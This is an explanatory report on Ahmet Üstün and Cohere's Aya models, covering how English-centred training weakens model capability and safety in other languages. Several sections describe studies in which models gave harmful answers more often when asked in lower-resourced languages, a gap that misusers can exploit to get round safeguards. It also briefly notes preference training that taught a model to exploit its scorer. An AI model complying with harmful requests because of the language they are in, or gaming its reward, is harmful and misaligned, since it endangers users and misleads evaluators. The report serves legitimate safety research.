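# Ahmet Üstün on the language gap in AI capability and safety

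## Who is Ahmet Üstün, and what has he said about the language gap?

Ahmet Üstün is a computational linguist at Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. He is a core developer of Aya, a family of multilingual models from Cohere's research lab, Cohere Labs (called Cohere For AI until 2025). Since 2024 Üstün has argued in talks and papers that the best language models mostly serve people who speak English or one of a few other languages. Several of the papers add that models are less safe in the languages their developers neglect. His own statements hardly touch on safety, so it is important to distinguish his claims from those of a group he worked in.

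The language gap is the shortfall in a model's capability and safety outside English and a few other dominant languages. A model has a capability gap if it solves fewer problems in Hausa than in English, and a safety gap if it refuses to help with a crime in English but agrees in Zulu. Both gaps remain. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents in eleven languages, the larger models of one family scored higher overall, but the gap between languages did not close. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), safety standards built for English still carry over badly to other languages.

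A lower-resourced language has little usable digital text, few datasets or little research support, however many people speak it. Cohere illustrates this by dividing the number of research papers on a language by its number of speakers. Hausa has about 70 million speakers and 1.5 papers per million of them, while Irish has 0.2 million speakers and 5,235 papers per million. That is roughly 100 papers on Hausa and 1,000 on Irish. Both languages still count as lower-resourced in *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the 101 languages of the team's first model, Aya 101, by how much data each has in research catalogues and on Wikipedia. This puts 51 of the 101 in the lower-resourced group. Üstün and colleagues call the grouping "inevitably imperfect", since no single measure can rank languages properly.

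### Career

Üstün came to multilingual AI through work on Turkish. According to his CV from his time as a doctoral student, he earned a degree in electrical and electronic engineering from Middle East Technical University in 2014, then worked as a software engineer for three years while completing a master's in cognitive science. His thesis was on how a program could learn the meanings of Turkish word parts. Turkish word endings express much of what English expresses in separate words. If a program treats every word form as a separate item, many forms will appear too rarely for it to learn them, especially when there is little training text. Several of his early papers address this problem. In 2017 he also co-founded a company, Comind AI, and won a Turkish state grant for a platform to teach children foreign languages through conversation.

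Üstün began a doctorate at the University of Groningen in November 2018. On his personal page from those years, he says he aims to find "efficient multilingual adaptation methods for low-resource languages" that avoid the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model of fixed size tends to get worse at each language as its developers add more. One of his answers was UDapter, a 2020 program for analysing grammar that adds small language-specific modules to a shared model so that the languages compete less for its capacity. During a 2021 internship at NAVER LABS Europe, a research centre in France, he applied similar modules to machine translation. Underline's *Ahmet Üstün* lists conference talks from this period, all technical. The University of Groningen's *Completed Dissertations* lists his doctorate under 2023.

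By that year he was publishing with Cohere researchers. The Aya 101 paper won a best paper award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in the field. He also works on topics other than multilingual AI. The bibliography *Ahmet Üstün* lists at least 46 papers between 2016 and 2025, and many of the recent ones are about making models cheaper to train and run, whatever the language. By March 2026, according to Meetup's *How to make AI more accessible across the Globe?*, he was leading Cohere's Code Agents team, which develops AI systems that write software on their own.

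### How developers train a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and a language can lose out at each of them.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts hidden words in a very large body of text. The training software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. How well the model learns a language depends heavily on how much of that language the text contains. Aya 101 started from mT5, a model with 13 billion parameters that Google had pretrained on 101 languages.

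A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on example requests and answers, a stage called instruction tuning. Üstün and colleagues cite a finding that 73% of the popular datasets for this stage were mainly English, and most of their paper is about assembling a broader mixture of data.

In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two answers is better, and the model being trained becomes more likely to produce answers like the better one. For the later Aya Expanse models, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Expanse*, had a separate model score several answers to each request, then trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. They had to produce their own multilingual preference data because nearly all existing preference datasets were in English only.

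A developer can keep a trained model on its own servers or release it with open weights, which means letting others download the trained parameters, sometimes under a licence that limits use. People with suitable hardware can then run the model themselves, study it, or train it further on a language its makers left out. Aya 101 came out under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but to download Cohere Labs' *aya-expanse-32b*, a user has to share contact details and accept a non-commercial licence.

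### What he has said in his own name

Cohere For AI released Aya 101 on 13 February 2024, and Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024) presented it as an answer to a language gap that could keep billions of people from using AI. The lab held an online launch event three days later. The programme, Cohere's *Celebrate Aya together!* (2024), lists Üstün as giving the benchmarking team's short talk, on measuring how well the model performs. His colleagues Zheng-Xin Yong, Hui-Lee Ooi and Julia Kreutzer gave the responsibility team's talk.

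He then presented Aya 101 to at least two outside audiences, with almost the same abstract. One talk was for BuzzRobot, an online series on AI research, and the other was for NAVER LABS Europe, where he had been an intern, on 25 June 2024. The abstract in NAVER LABS Europe's *Aya* (2024) opens with the claim that access to breakthroughs in language models has been "limited to speakers of only a few, primarily English, languages". The rest describes the open-source model and training data that the project produced in response. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries helped make the data, which includes original examples by native speakers of 65 languages. The abstract does not cover harmful answers or safeguards, but it is short, and he may well have discussed safety in the talk or in answer to questions.

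BuzzRobot's announcement, *Aya, a multilingual language model for 101 languages by Cohere*, describes him as the leader of the Aya initiative, while NAVER LABS Europe's announcement describes him as one of its leading members. NAVER's description is probably right, since Cohere named Sara Hooker, then head of its lab, as project lead at the launch.

On 12 November 2024 he spoke about Aya Expanse in an online session with two Cohere colleagues, Beyza Ermiş and İrem Ergün. Bilkent University's *Training Your Own State-of-the-Art Models & Building Aya Expanse* (2024) lists the topics as training techniques, the model's design and how to deploy large models. He also appears in a promotional video for Aya Expanse, where Cohere's *Text Aya in your language on WhatsApp* introduces him as someone who helped build the model and also "uses it to connect". In 2025 he gave a keynote at a workshop of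 the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference. The entry for Üstün's *Keynote #1* has no abstract, but the workshop was on modular and decentralised training, which is closer to his doctoral work than to the language gap.

His clearest statement so far is the abstract of a March 2026 talk to the Munich NLP community about Tiny Aya. According to Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time*, this model family covers more than 70 languages with 3.35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a user's own device. Writing in the first person, Üstün says the goal is to put powerful AI within reach of everyone, "not just those with access to large-scale compute or dominant languages". Here he adds computing power as a separate barrier. A model that handles Yoruba well is of limited use to a Yoruba speaker who cannot afford the hardware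 or connection it needs, so the talk was to cover efficient training as well as multilingual data.

Üstün appears to have given no published interviews about AI safety in English or Turkish. The heads of the lab have spoken to the press about its multilingual work instead. Hooker discussed it with Fortune (2025), and Marzieh Fadaee, who took over the lab in September 2025, gave an interview about it to World Summit AI.

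### Papers he led

Papers are harder to attribute to one person because they often have many authors. It seems fair to say that Üstün led those where he is the first-listed author or a corresponding author, meaning one of the people who answer readers' questions about the paper. Three such papers, all from 2024, deal with the language gap. He is listed first of 17 authors on the Aya 101 paper, though a footnote marks more than one person as first author, and he and Hooker are its corresponding authors. They have the same role on the Aya Expanse report. *Aya 23* lists Aryabumi, Üstün and Hooker as corresponding authors.

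Üstün and colleagues also discuss safety in these papers. They start from the machine learning principle that training data should resemble the world in which people will use the model. Instruction data that is mostly English breaks this principle, and whether a language has any data depends more on past access to technology than on how many people speak it. They list several consequences: weaker performance outside the favoured languages, biases against the other languages, higher costs for their speakers, and "critical security and safety flaws for all users". In a full section on safety, they warn that a model trained and tested for safety only in English may refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. As a fix, they propose safety context distillation, which trains a model on a teacher model's safe answers to harmful requests.

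They tested only cases where users ask outright for help with something harmful. They did not test expert attacks, and they call the resulting picture "surely incomplete".

The later reports add little to the argument. Aryabumi and colleagues say that progress has centred on English and that models do poorly outside a handful of languages. Dang and colleagues describe a "stark gap" in performance and repeat the line about safety flaws almost word for word. The Aya 101 and Aya Expanse introductions both cite other researchers' studies for that line, so it shows that Üstün and his co-authors accept the claim, but the evidence is in those studies.

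### Papers he co-signed

Üstün has many co-authors on other papers. ML Anthology's *Üstün, Ahmet* lists him sixth of 13 authors on *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of a public ranking of AI models. The Tiny Aya technical report has 26 authors, with Üstün third from last, according to the reference in *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), so his Munich abstract is better evidence of his own view of that model.

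*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2025) makes the safety and policy case in full, for policymakers as well as researchers. Üstün is thirteenth of the 16 authors and is not one of the five corresponding authors.

Peppin and colleagues argue that AI developers and safety researchers concentrate on English and a few other languages. As a result, they say, models are less capable and more likely to produce harmful answers in other languages, which malicious users can use to get around safeguards. They expect the gap to widen unless governments and companies support datasets made with fluent speakers, disclose how models perform in each language, and fund multilingual research, including computing power for regions that lack it. They also complain that the main international safety efforts, including the European Union's AI Act and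 the commitments that 16 AI companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, make no explicit or prominent mention of languages.

Üstün has made some of these points on his own, especially about who has access to models and computing power. Some of the evidence is also his, since Peppin and colleagues rely on the safety training in the Aya 101 paper to show that developers can reduce harm in many languages at once. By signing, he presumably endorsed the general position. But his talk abstracts and the three reports he led contain nothing like the criticism of the Seoul commitments and the AI Act or the recommendations to governments, so these are best credited to the group.

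## Why would English-centred training make models weaker and less safe in other languages?

Peppin and colleagues trace the language gap to shortages of text, instruction data, computing power and local researchers. These shortages make one another worse, because the people best placed to write more text in a neglected language often lack the money and equipment to do so.

### From scarce text to weaker models

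Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that easily available text covers only around 1,500 of the about 7,000 languages spoken today. Much of that text is of poor quality. Developers usually use software to remove low-quality passages from their training text, but its rules may work less well in languages they weren't written for. A developer can therefore end up with less text in a lower-resourced language and a worse selection of it.

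Instruction data is even more lopsided, since nearly all of it is in English. A model may be trained on a fair amount of Swahili text but very few Swahili requests paired with good answers, so it has to apply what it learned from English examples.

Computing power tends to be scarce in the same places as data, a combination known as the "low-resource double-bind". In parts of Africa and Southeast Asia, researchers struggle to afford even to test existing models, and training a new one costs far more. Most people who build datasets work in a few rich countries. People elsewhere have less funding, less institutional support and fewer ways into the field. During the Aya project, power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early, and a keen group of 35 Burmese contributors withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

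The shortages of text and instruction data are well measured, because researchers can count datasets and Wikipedia pages. There is also good reason to think these shortages cause weak performance, since Peppin and colleagues report that adding data was one of the most effective ways to improve the Aya models, even when much of it was machine-translated. It seems very likely that computing power and local researchers matter too, but this is more of an inference. The evidence is mostly case histories, and Peppin and colleagues do not estimate how much of the gap either explains.

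### A loop that could widen the gap

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, lists it among the training material for Claude Fable 5.1.

Peppin and colleagues worry that training models on examples written by other models favours languages that models already handle well. A model with excellent English can write thousands of good English examples, and the next model trained on them gets better at English. Its Hausa examples will contain more mistakes. If the developer discards them, the next model improves little in Hausa, and if the developer keeps them, the next model learns the mistakes. Developers also use models to grade answers, and a grader with weak Hausa may miss these mistakes.

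This loop is a prediction. Peppin and colleagues do not track any language through several generations of models to see whether it fell further behind. The loop could also run in reverse, because once a model writes passable Hausa, it can produce Hausa text much faster than volunteers can. The Aya team got better coverage from combining human, translated and synthetic data than from human data alone. So the effect probably depends on how good a model's Hausa already is and on whether its developer has it generate Hausa text.

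### Why the same text can cost three times as much

Before a language model reads a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. Developers usually build this list with a program that starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent pairs in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get a token each, while a common word in Burmese may take several.

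The script also affects how many tokens a text needs. Computers usually store an unaccented Latin letter as one byte, but letters in most other scripts take two or three. When the list has no good match for a word, the software may have to break it down into bytes, and Burmese takes more bytes than English. Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in several non-Latin scripts.

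Suppose a health leaflet takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in another language, and a company charges $5 per million tokens. Reading the leaflet costs half a cent in English and one and a half cents in the other language. The leaflet also takes up three times as much of the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once, so a context of 120,000 tokens fits 120 copies in English but only 40 in the other language. Answers in the other language are also slower, because the model writes one token at a time.

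The real difference can be larger. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), from South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the United Nations Development Programme, put the cost of using AI in lower-resourced languages at up to five times the cost in English. In *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, they call the combination of higher prices and worse answers a "double tax".

Token counts are the easiest part of the argument to check, since anyone with the tokenizer can run the same text through it in two languages. The counts also differ from model to model. A developer who builds the tokenizer's vocabulary from a more balanced sample of languages can reduce the extra tokens that other languages need without making the model larger.

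### From weaker answers to unsafe ones

Peppin and colleagues distinguish two harms that could follow when safety training in English fails to carry over to other languages. The first is to ordinary users. Someone who asks about a medicine in Hausa might get a dangerous or irrelevant answer where an English speaker would get a sensible warning. The second is deliberate misuse, because people who want harmful help can exploit the weaker safeguards, whatever their own language.

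In the best-known measurement, now quite old, Shen, Tan and colleagues (*The Language Barrier*, 2024) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the same harmful requests in nine higher-resourced and nine lower-resourced languages, and had it label each answer as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. In their summary, 35% of answers in the lower-resourced languages were harmful, compared with 1% in the higher-resourced ones. About 80% of answers in the lower-resourced languages were relevant, compared with nearly 100% in the higher-resourced ones.

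Their results for individual languages are slightly different. The harmful rate ranges from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo and averages 30%, while an average of 74% of answers were relevant. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers. Counting those, about 22% of all answers in the lower-resourced languages were harmful, still far above 1%. Shen and colleagues relied on machine translation and could not afford a thorough human check of the grades, so the exact figures are uncertain.

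Peppin and colleagues use this study to illustrate harm to ordinary users. It found that GPT-4's safeguards were weaker in those languages, but every request in it was malicious, so it did not measure how often people with innocent questions got harmful answers. The link between weaker safeguards and harm to ordinary users is still largely inferred.

Shen and colleagues also used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to look for the cause. They measured the harmful rate of the model before safety training, the model after instruction tuning on safety examples translated into each language, and Meta's chat version.

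| Version of Llama 2 | Higher-resourced languages | Lower-resourced languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| After training on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in all the languages. The training helped in both groups of languages, but it helped much more in the higher-resourced group, which created the gap. This happened even when every language had the same set of translated examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably comes from pretraining, where the model had seen too little of some languages to learn much from safety examples in them.

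That is plausible, but their direct test of it is weak. They repeated the safety training on a version of Llama 2 that had been through extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both the lower-resourced languages and the others, so the gap between them did not shrink. Bad translations could also explain part of the result, because the Hausa and Igbo safety examples were machine-translated. Üstün and colleagues later reduced harmful answers in several languages with safety context distillation, so later training can clearly help a lot.

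Researchers have studied safety much less in other languages than in English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", then removed the 28% of papers that were about something else. Among the remaining papers, almost ten times as many covered English as Chinese, the second most common language. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

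Yong and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere Labs, describe the gap between English-only research and research on other languages as widening, and in absolute terms it is. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the whole field grew greatly in that time, and the English-only share was 73% in 2021 and 77% in 2024. Research on other languages is growing nearly as fast as research on English, from a much lower base.

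Counting papers reveals little about what companies do privately, so Yong and colleagues looked at top models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Of 24 models with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and testing. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

### How large is the gap in 2026?

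The best models now do very well on tests of knowledge in many languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, a similar test in English and ten Indian languages. Because no score can exceed 100%, the other languages in Global MMLU can trail English by at most about six points on average.

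A single language could still be far behind. If 41 languages scored 95% and the last scored 53%, the average would be 94%. Anthropic gives no results for individual languages on either test, though it says that "output quality varies by language". Exam questions also cover only part of what people use models for.

Safety results are harder to find. Anthropic tests how Claude handles plainly harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, and 99.53% of the time with them. These are good results, but they combine all seven languages, each of which has many speakers and a lot of digital text, so they are almost no help in judging how safe the model is in Yoruba.

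The most detailed comparison partly contradicts the claim that models are less safe outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers to harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of models from five families, running most models at four settings that control how random the answers are. GPT and Claude models were generally less safe outside English, but 22 configurations failed more often in English than in lower-resourced languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

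Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to help with the Bengali requests because it did not understand them, and found that it had misunderstood only about 2% of the time. They also found a similar reversal with a second set of requests. However, the 22 configurations come from far fewer models, and several of these, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by 2026. The study does not show how the strongest current models behave.

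Even so, the finding that Grok and DeepSeek models did worse in English challenges any claim that English-centred training always makes models less safe in other languages. The Llama 2 results suggest a partial explanation. If the gap arises because English safety training fails to carry over, a model with weak safeguards in English has less safety to lose in other languages. That might explain the result for Grok, the least safe family overall, but not for DeepSeek, which was among the safest. Zhang and colleagues do not know why the reversal happens.

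Their study does find a more specific weakness in lower-resourced languages. They used a statistical model to separate each AI model's overall safety from the difficulty of each request and the difficulty added by the language. On this measure, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the figure was between 17% and 27%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation specific to a request and language, though a few very bad translations produced some of the most extreme results.

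AI companies now acknowledge the problem. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. According to this brief, safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", and where it does, it covers only a few well-resourced ones. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages. The brief is a useful admission from the industry, but it adds little independent evidence that safety gets worse outside English, because its evidence for that comes mainly from the studies by Zhang and Shen and their colleagues.

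Companies often put separate filters around a model to catch harmful requests and answers, and the Frontier Model Forum says it is unclear whether the failures come from the model, the filters or both. If the filters are at fault, retraining the model will not be enough.

For many languages, nobody can yet measure a model's safety properly. A refusal is evidence of safety only if the model understood the request, and Song and colleagues say that most lower-resourced languages do not meet the basic conditions for systematic testing.

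Governments and companies took a first step in February 2026, when the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produced two voluntary pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* calls the language pledge the first of its kind and notes that it is not binding.

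This partly answers the complaint Peppin and colleagues made nine months earlier that major safety agreements left out languages. But a promise to help build tests is much weaker than a promise to publish results for each language. Anthropic signed in February, but its September system card still gave only averages.

### Would larger models close the gap anyway?

Closing the language gap may not need special effort, because models have improved very quickly and a large general model can apply what it learns in one language to another. In Stanford University's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind*, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo says that both theory and practice support this kind of sharing, and gives Spanish and Italian as an example. Recent average scores on Global MMLU also look encouraging, at 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 94.0% for Fable 5.1. An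 Igbo speaker benefits hugely when a model goes from poor to good in Igbo, even if it is still better in English.

Marzieh Fadaee, the head of Cohere Labs, disagrees. In World Summit AI's interview *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem* (2026), she was asked for the biggest misconception about building AI for the whole world and answered, "Maybe that scaling solves everything." She accepts that larger models are more capable, but argues that whose languages and customs a model represents depends on how developers choose the training data, the tests and the people who judge the answers, not on the model's size. She adds that average scores hide "the long tail of performance", the languages in which a model does worst.

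Fadaee has a stake in this because she runs a lab that specialises in multilingual models, and she offers no measurements in the interview. But the evidence so far mostly supports her. Spanish and Italian are an easy case for sharing because they are closely related and both have plenty of text. A language with few well-documented relatives may gain much less. The agent tests in *OmnilingualGAIA2* come closer to testing the objection directly, and in them the larger models of one family did not close the gap. Size also does not explain why Grok and GPT models have opposite safety patterns.

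Claude's scores could have risen because of larger models, deliberate work of the kind Fadaee recommends, or both. Anthropic does not say how much multilingual data it used or how much work it put into languages other than English, so the scores do not settle the objection that model size is enough without special effort.

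## How far do open models and community-made data close the gap?

The Aya project tries to close the language gap without waiting for larger models. Its teams collect training data in neglected languages, partly from their speakers, and release the resulting models for others to use. Üstün led the reports on Aya 101 and Aya Expanse and was one of three principal senior advisers on Tiny Aya, so these models are a good test of the approach he favours.

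### How the Aya team made its data

The project's roughly 3,000 volunteers could use its website to write a new request and answer, edit an existing pair or rate other people's work. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, count about 204,000 such pairs in 65 languages, roughly two-thirds new and one-third edited. Some of this material would be hard to get any other way. For example, Telugu speakers added poems in the traditional Sathakam form, and several volunteers worked on their entries with their grandparents.

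The team made another 513 million examples in 114 languages, largely with templates and machine translation. A template is a request with a gap to fill, such as "Summarise this article" followed by a space for the article. Once a fluent speaker has written one, a program can apply it to every item in an existing dataset. The team translated 19 datasets with NLLB, a model from Meta.

Üstün and colleagues trained Aya 101 mostly on machine-translated text, although the model is known for its volunteers. Of the about 25 million examples used to train the final model, 70% were translated, 20% came from templates and older datasets, and 10% came from the volunteers. Even to reach 10%, the researchers had to show the model each volunteer example about 12 times.

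Aya 101 was an advance in early 2024. The main alternatives were mT0 and BLOOMZ, open models that cover 46 languages. On four language-understanding tests, Aya 101 averaged 73.9%, mT0 72.9% and BLOOMZ 65.5%, although BLOOMZ has 13 times as many parameters as Aya 101. The lead over mT0 is small, but Aya 101 covers more than twice as many languages. A version of mT0 that the team built for the same 101 languages scored only 65.8%.

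Professional raters in seven languages also preferred Aya 101's answers to those of the two mT0 models, 77% of the time on average. They still complained of repetition, factual errors and bad grammar, especially in Russian and Serbian. On a set of four-option exam questions, Aya 101 got 37.3% right, where guessing would get 25%.

### Is translated data good enough?

Translation leaves unnatural wording, known as translationese, and some researchers consider translated data too poor to train on. Peppin and colleagues accept that translationese is a problem but say that for rare languages the benefit of the additional data outweighs it.

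The best evidence on community-made data comes from an experiment in which Üstün and colleagues trained Aya on three mixtures of the same sources. The model trained on the most volunteer data generally did worst. The one trained on the most translated data was best at translation and beat the template-heavy one at open-ended answers, winning 47% of comparisons and losing 31%. But the volunteer-heavy model was trained on each volunteer example more than 30 times, and they attribute its poor results to this repetition rather than to the quality of the examples. The experiment therefore shows that 200,000 human examples cannot replace millions of translated ones, but not that a translated example is as useful as a human one.

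Singh and colleagues found that raters gave volunteers' original entries a thumbs-up about 81% of the time, more than any other source. Translation can destroy the meaning of a request. One English question asked whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. The bleak is a fish, but the Spanish version asked about "discouraged or tired". Even a perfect translation keeps the English text's subjects and assumptions. Üstün and colleagues suspect that translation errors caused many of Aya 101's odd sentences, and describe the trade-off as "not well understood yet".

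Later work at Cohere tries to remove translationese. Dang and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to prefer answers written directly in a language over worse ones translated from English. The Tiny Aya team still starts from translation, but has other models rewrite some of the requests to sound natural and refer to local things. Peppin and colleagues are probably right about languages with almost no other data, but their case is much weaker for a language like Turkish, where good models can already write usable examples.

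### Teaching a model to refuse in many languages

For safety context distillation, Üstün and colleagues took 1,360 harmful requests per language from two public collections, using machine translation for languages the collections lacked. An early version of Aya, the teacher model, wrote the safe answers. Each request came with an instruction in the same language telling the teacher to check for harmful intent and, if it found any, to explain that it does not help with such things. The team then added the requests and answers to the training data without the instruction. The resulting model, Aya Safe, learned to refuse harmful requests without being given the instruction.

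Leaving the instruction on permanently has two drawbacks, although it would be simpler. Such instructions tend to make models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and this one made Aya about 19% more likely to produce toxic text about racial and gender groups.

The team tested Aya Safe on 120 new harmful requests per language. Human raters in Arabic, English and Hindi found that the share of harmful answers fell from 89–90% to 4–11%. Üstün and colleagues report this as a reduction of 78–89%, which seems to mean percentage points, since the relative fall is about 88–96%. GPT-4 graded answers in a wider set of languages, including Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, and rated an average of 5% as harmful after training. Scores on general tests fell slightly, by 0.2 to 3.2 points.

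Before this training, Aya was at least as safe in other languages as in English. GPT-4 graded it as less harmful in Zulu (65%) and Scottish Gaelic (71%), apparently because it was worse at giving usable instructions in those languages. This fits the Llama 2 results, in which the gap between languages appeared only after safety training.

The experiment is strong evidence that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in many languages at once, but it covers a narrow part of safety. Human raters judged responses only in languages with plenty of data, so the Zulu and Gaelic results depend on GPT-4's ratings. The test requests came from one of the collections used in training, which may make the model look safer than it is. They were also translated from English, and Üstün and colleagues acknowledge that they capture an "Anglo-centric view of harmfulness".

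Refusal is also only one part of safety. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises multilingual safety tests for judging safety only by whether a model refuses, which misses cases where the model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption, for example that a herbal remedy can replace insulin. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that people often mix languages, such as Hindi and English, and discuss local religion and politics, but standard tests rarely cover either.

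Users of Aya 101 may not even have these safeguards, because the version Üstün and colleagues call the final model is not Aya Safe.

### Many languages or fewer done well?

Because of the curse of multilinguality, a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between covering many languages and doing a few well. Aya 101 covered many, and its quality suffered. Its team had to build on mT5, an old model, because no better open model covered as many languages. They also suspected that 13 billion parameters were far too few for 101 languages.

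Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, which build on Cohere's newer Command models, cover only 23 languages. More than half of the world's people speak at least one of these languages, but they do not include Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili or Bengali. None of the 23 is lower-resourced, so Aya Expanse does not directly help the people whose languages models handle worst.

The narrower focus did allow better training. No single model is the best teacher in every language, so Dang and colleagues trained several teacher models for different groups of languages. Every teacher model generated an answer to each request, and a scoring model picked the best one for the training data.

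Preference training first used the teachers' scored answers, then new answers from the model itself. The team stopped after three rounds on the model's own answers because further rounds added little and sometimes taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring model.

Throughout training, the Aya Expanse team also merged models by averaging their parameters. They trained separate models on different language families, with English, Spanish and French in every group, and then merged them. Together, these steps raised the share of head-to-head comparisons won against Google's Gemma 2 9B from 39.1% for the predecessor to 60.4% for the smaller Aya Expanse model.

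Aya Expanse also has some outside support. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation, used the 32-billion-parameter version instead of Gemma 3 27B because it did better in more language pairs, but also to include a wider variety of models.

### What Tiny Aya achieves

Tiny Aya is a much smaller model that returns to wide coverage, with 70 languages, ten of them African. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) describe a tokenizer that gives more weight to smaller language families and scripts. As a result, Khmer, Telugu and Gujarati need fewer tokens than in similar models, which reduces the extra cost for their speakers.

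The team again used several teachers: Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command A. This time Command A combined the best parts of their answers into a new one instead of choosing one answer. The team also merged regional models with the global one to make three regional variants, called Earth (Africa and West Asia), Fire (South Asia) and Water (Europe and Asia-Pacific). The variants helped most with translation, especially into South Asian languages.

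Salamanca and colleagues compared the global version with other small open models, including these two:

| Test | Tiny Aya | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers, 66 languages (score out of 100) | 86.9 | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Spread of those scores between languages (standard deviation) | 6.2 | 24.9 | 18.3 |
| School mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| School mathematics, African languages only | 39.2% | 17.6% | 20.9% |
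| Global MMLU exam questions, 42 languages | 44.9% | 45.3% | 54.8% |
| Safe answers, average of 10 languages | 91.1% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| Safe answers, worst of the 10 languages | 87.0% | 79.9% | 53.7% |
| Harmless English requests refused | 10.4% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Tiny Aya is much more consistent across languages in open-ended answers, and about twice as good as the other two at mathematics in African languages. This is good evidence that choosing data carefully can narrow the gap without a larger model. But Qwen3.5 is better on knowledge and on mathematics overall, even with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

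The safety results are promising but less certain. Command A judged whether each answer was safe, but it had also written much of Tiny Aya's training data under an instruction to give only safe and helpful answers. Tiny Aya may therefore have learned Command A's standard of safety. The safety scores also partly measure language skill. An older Qwen model gave safe answers to under 2% of harmful requests in Swahili, but 91% of its answers were invalid and only 7% were unsafe.

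Small open models are still far behind the best commercial ones. Tiny Aya scores 44.9% on Global MMLU and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 94%, and differences in test conditions are very unlikely to explain so large a gap. An Igbo speaker with a good internet connection and some money will probably do better with the commercial model. Tiny Aya is more useful to someone who needs a model that works offline. A compressed version takes up about 2 gigabytes, loses 1.4 points on open-ended answers and runs at a comfortable speed on a recent iPhone.

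### Who speaks for a language?

The Aya volunteers were spread very unevenly across languages. Singh and colleagues report a median of 15 contributors per language, but one person wrote or edited all the Zulu entries, and another all the Sindhi ones. In 12 languages, five or fewer people did all the work. Malagasy has 14,597 entries and Kurdish has 79. About 68% of the registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35.

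A model can learn a single contributor's habits as if they were typical of the language. One volunteer submitted 3,684 entries in Somali, Arabic and English without understanding that each was supposed to start with a request. Entries from a larger group can also be one-sided. Üstün and colleagues warn that French entries may cover the history and food of France but contain little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

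Fluency does not guarantee cultural knowledge either. Salamanca and colleagues asked models, in a given country's own language, whether behaviour in short stories was acceptable there. The best of the Tiny Aya versions beat Gemma 3 4B in only 39 of 75 countries, even with the advantage of comparing several versions against a single Gemma model. On everyday questions about local life, Tiny Aya was ahead in 8 of 16 countries and regions. Models also tended to answer these questions better in English than in the local language, especially for Africa and South Asia.

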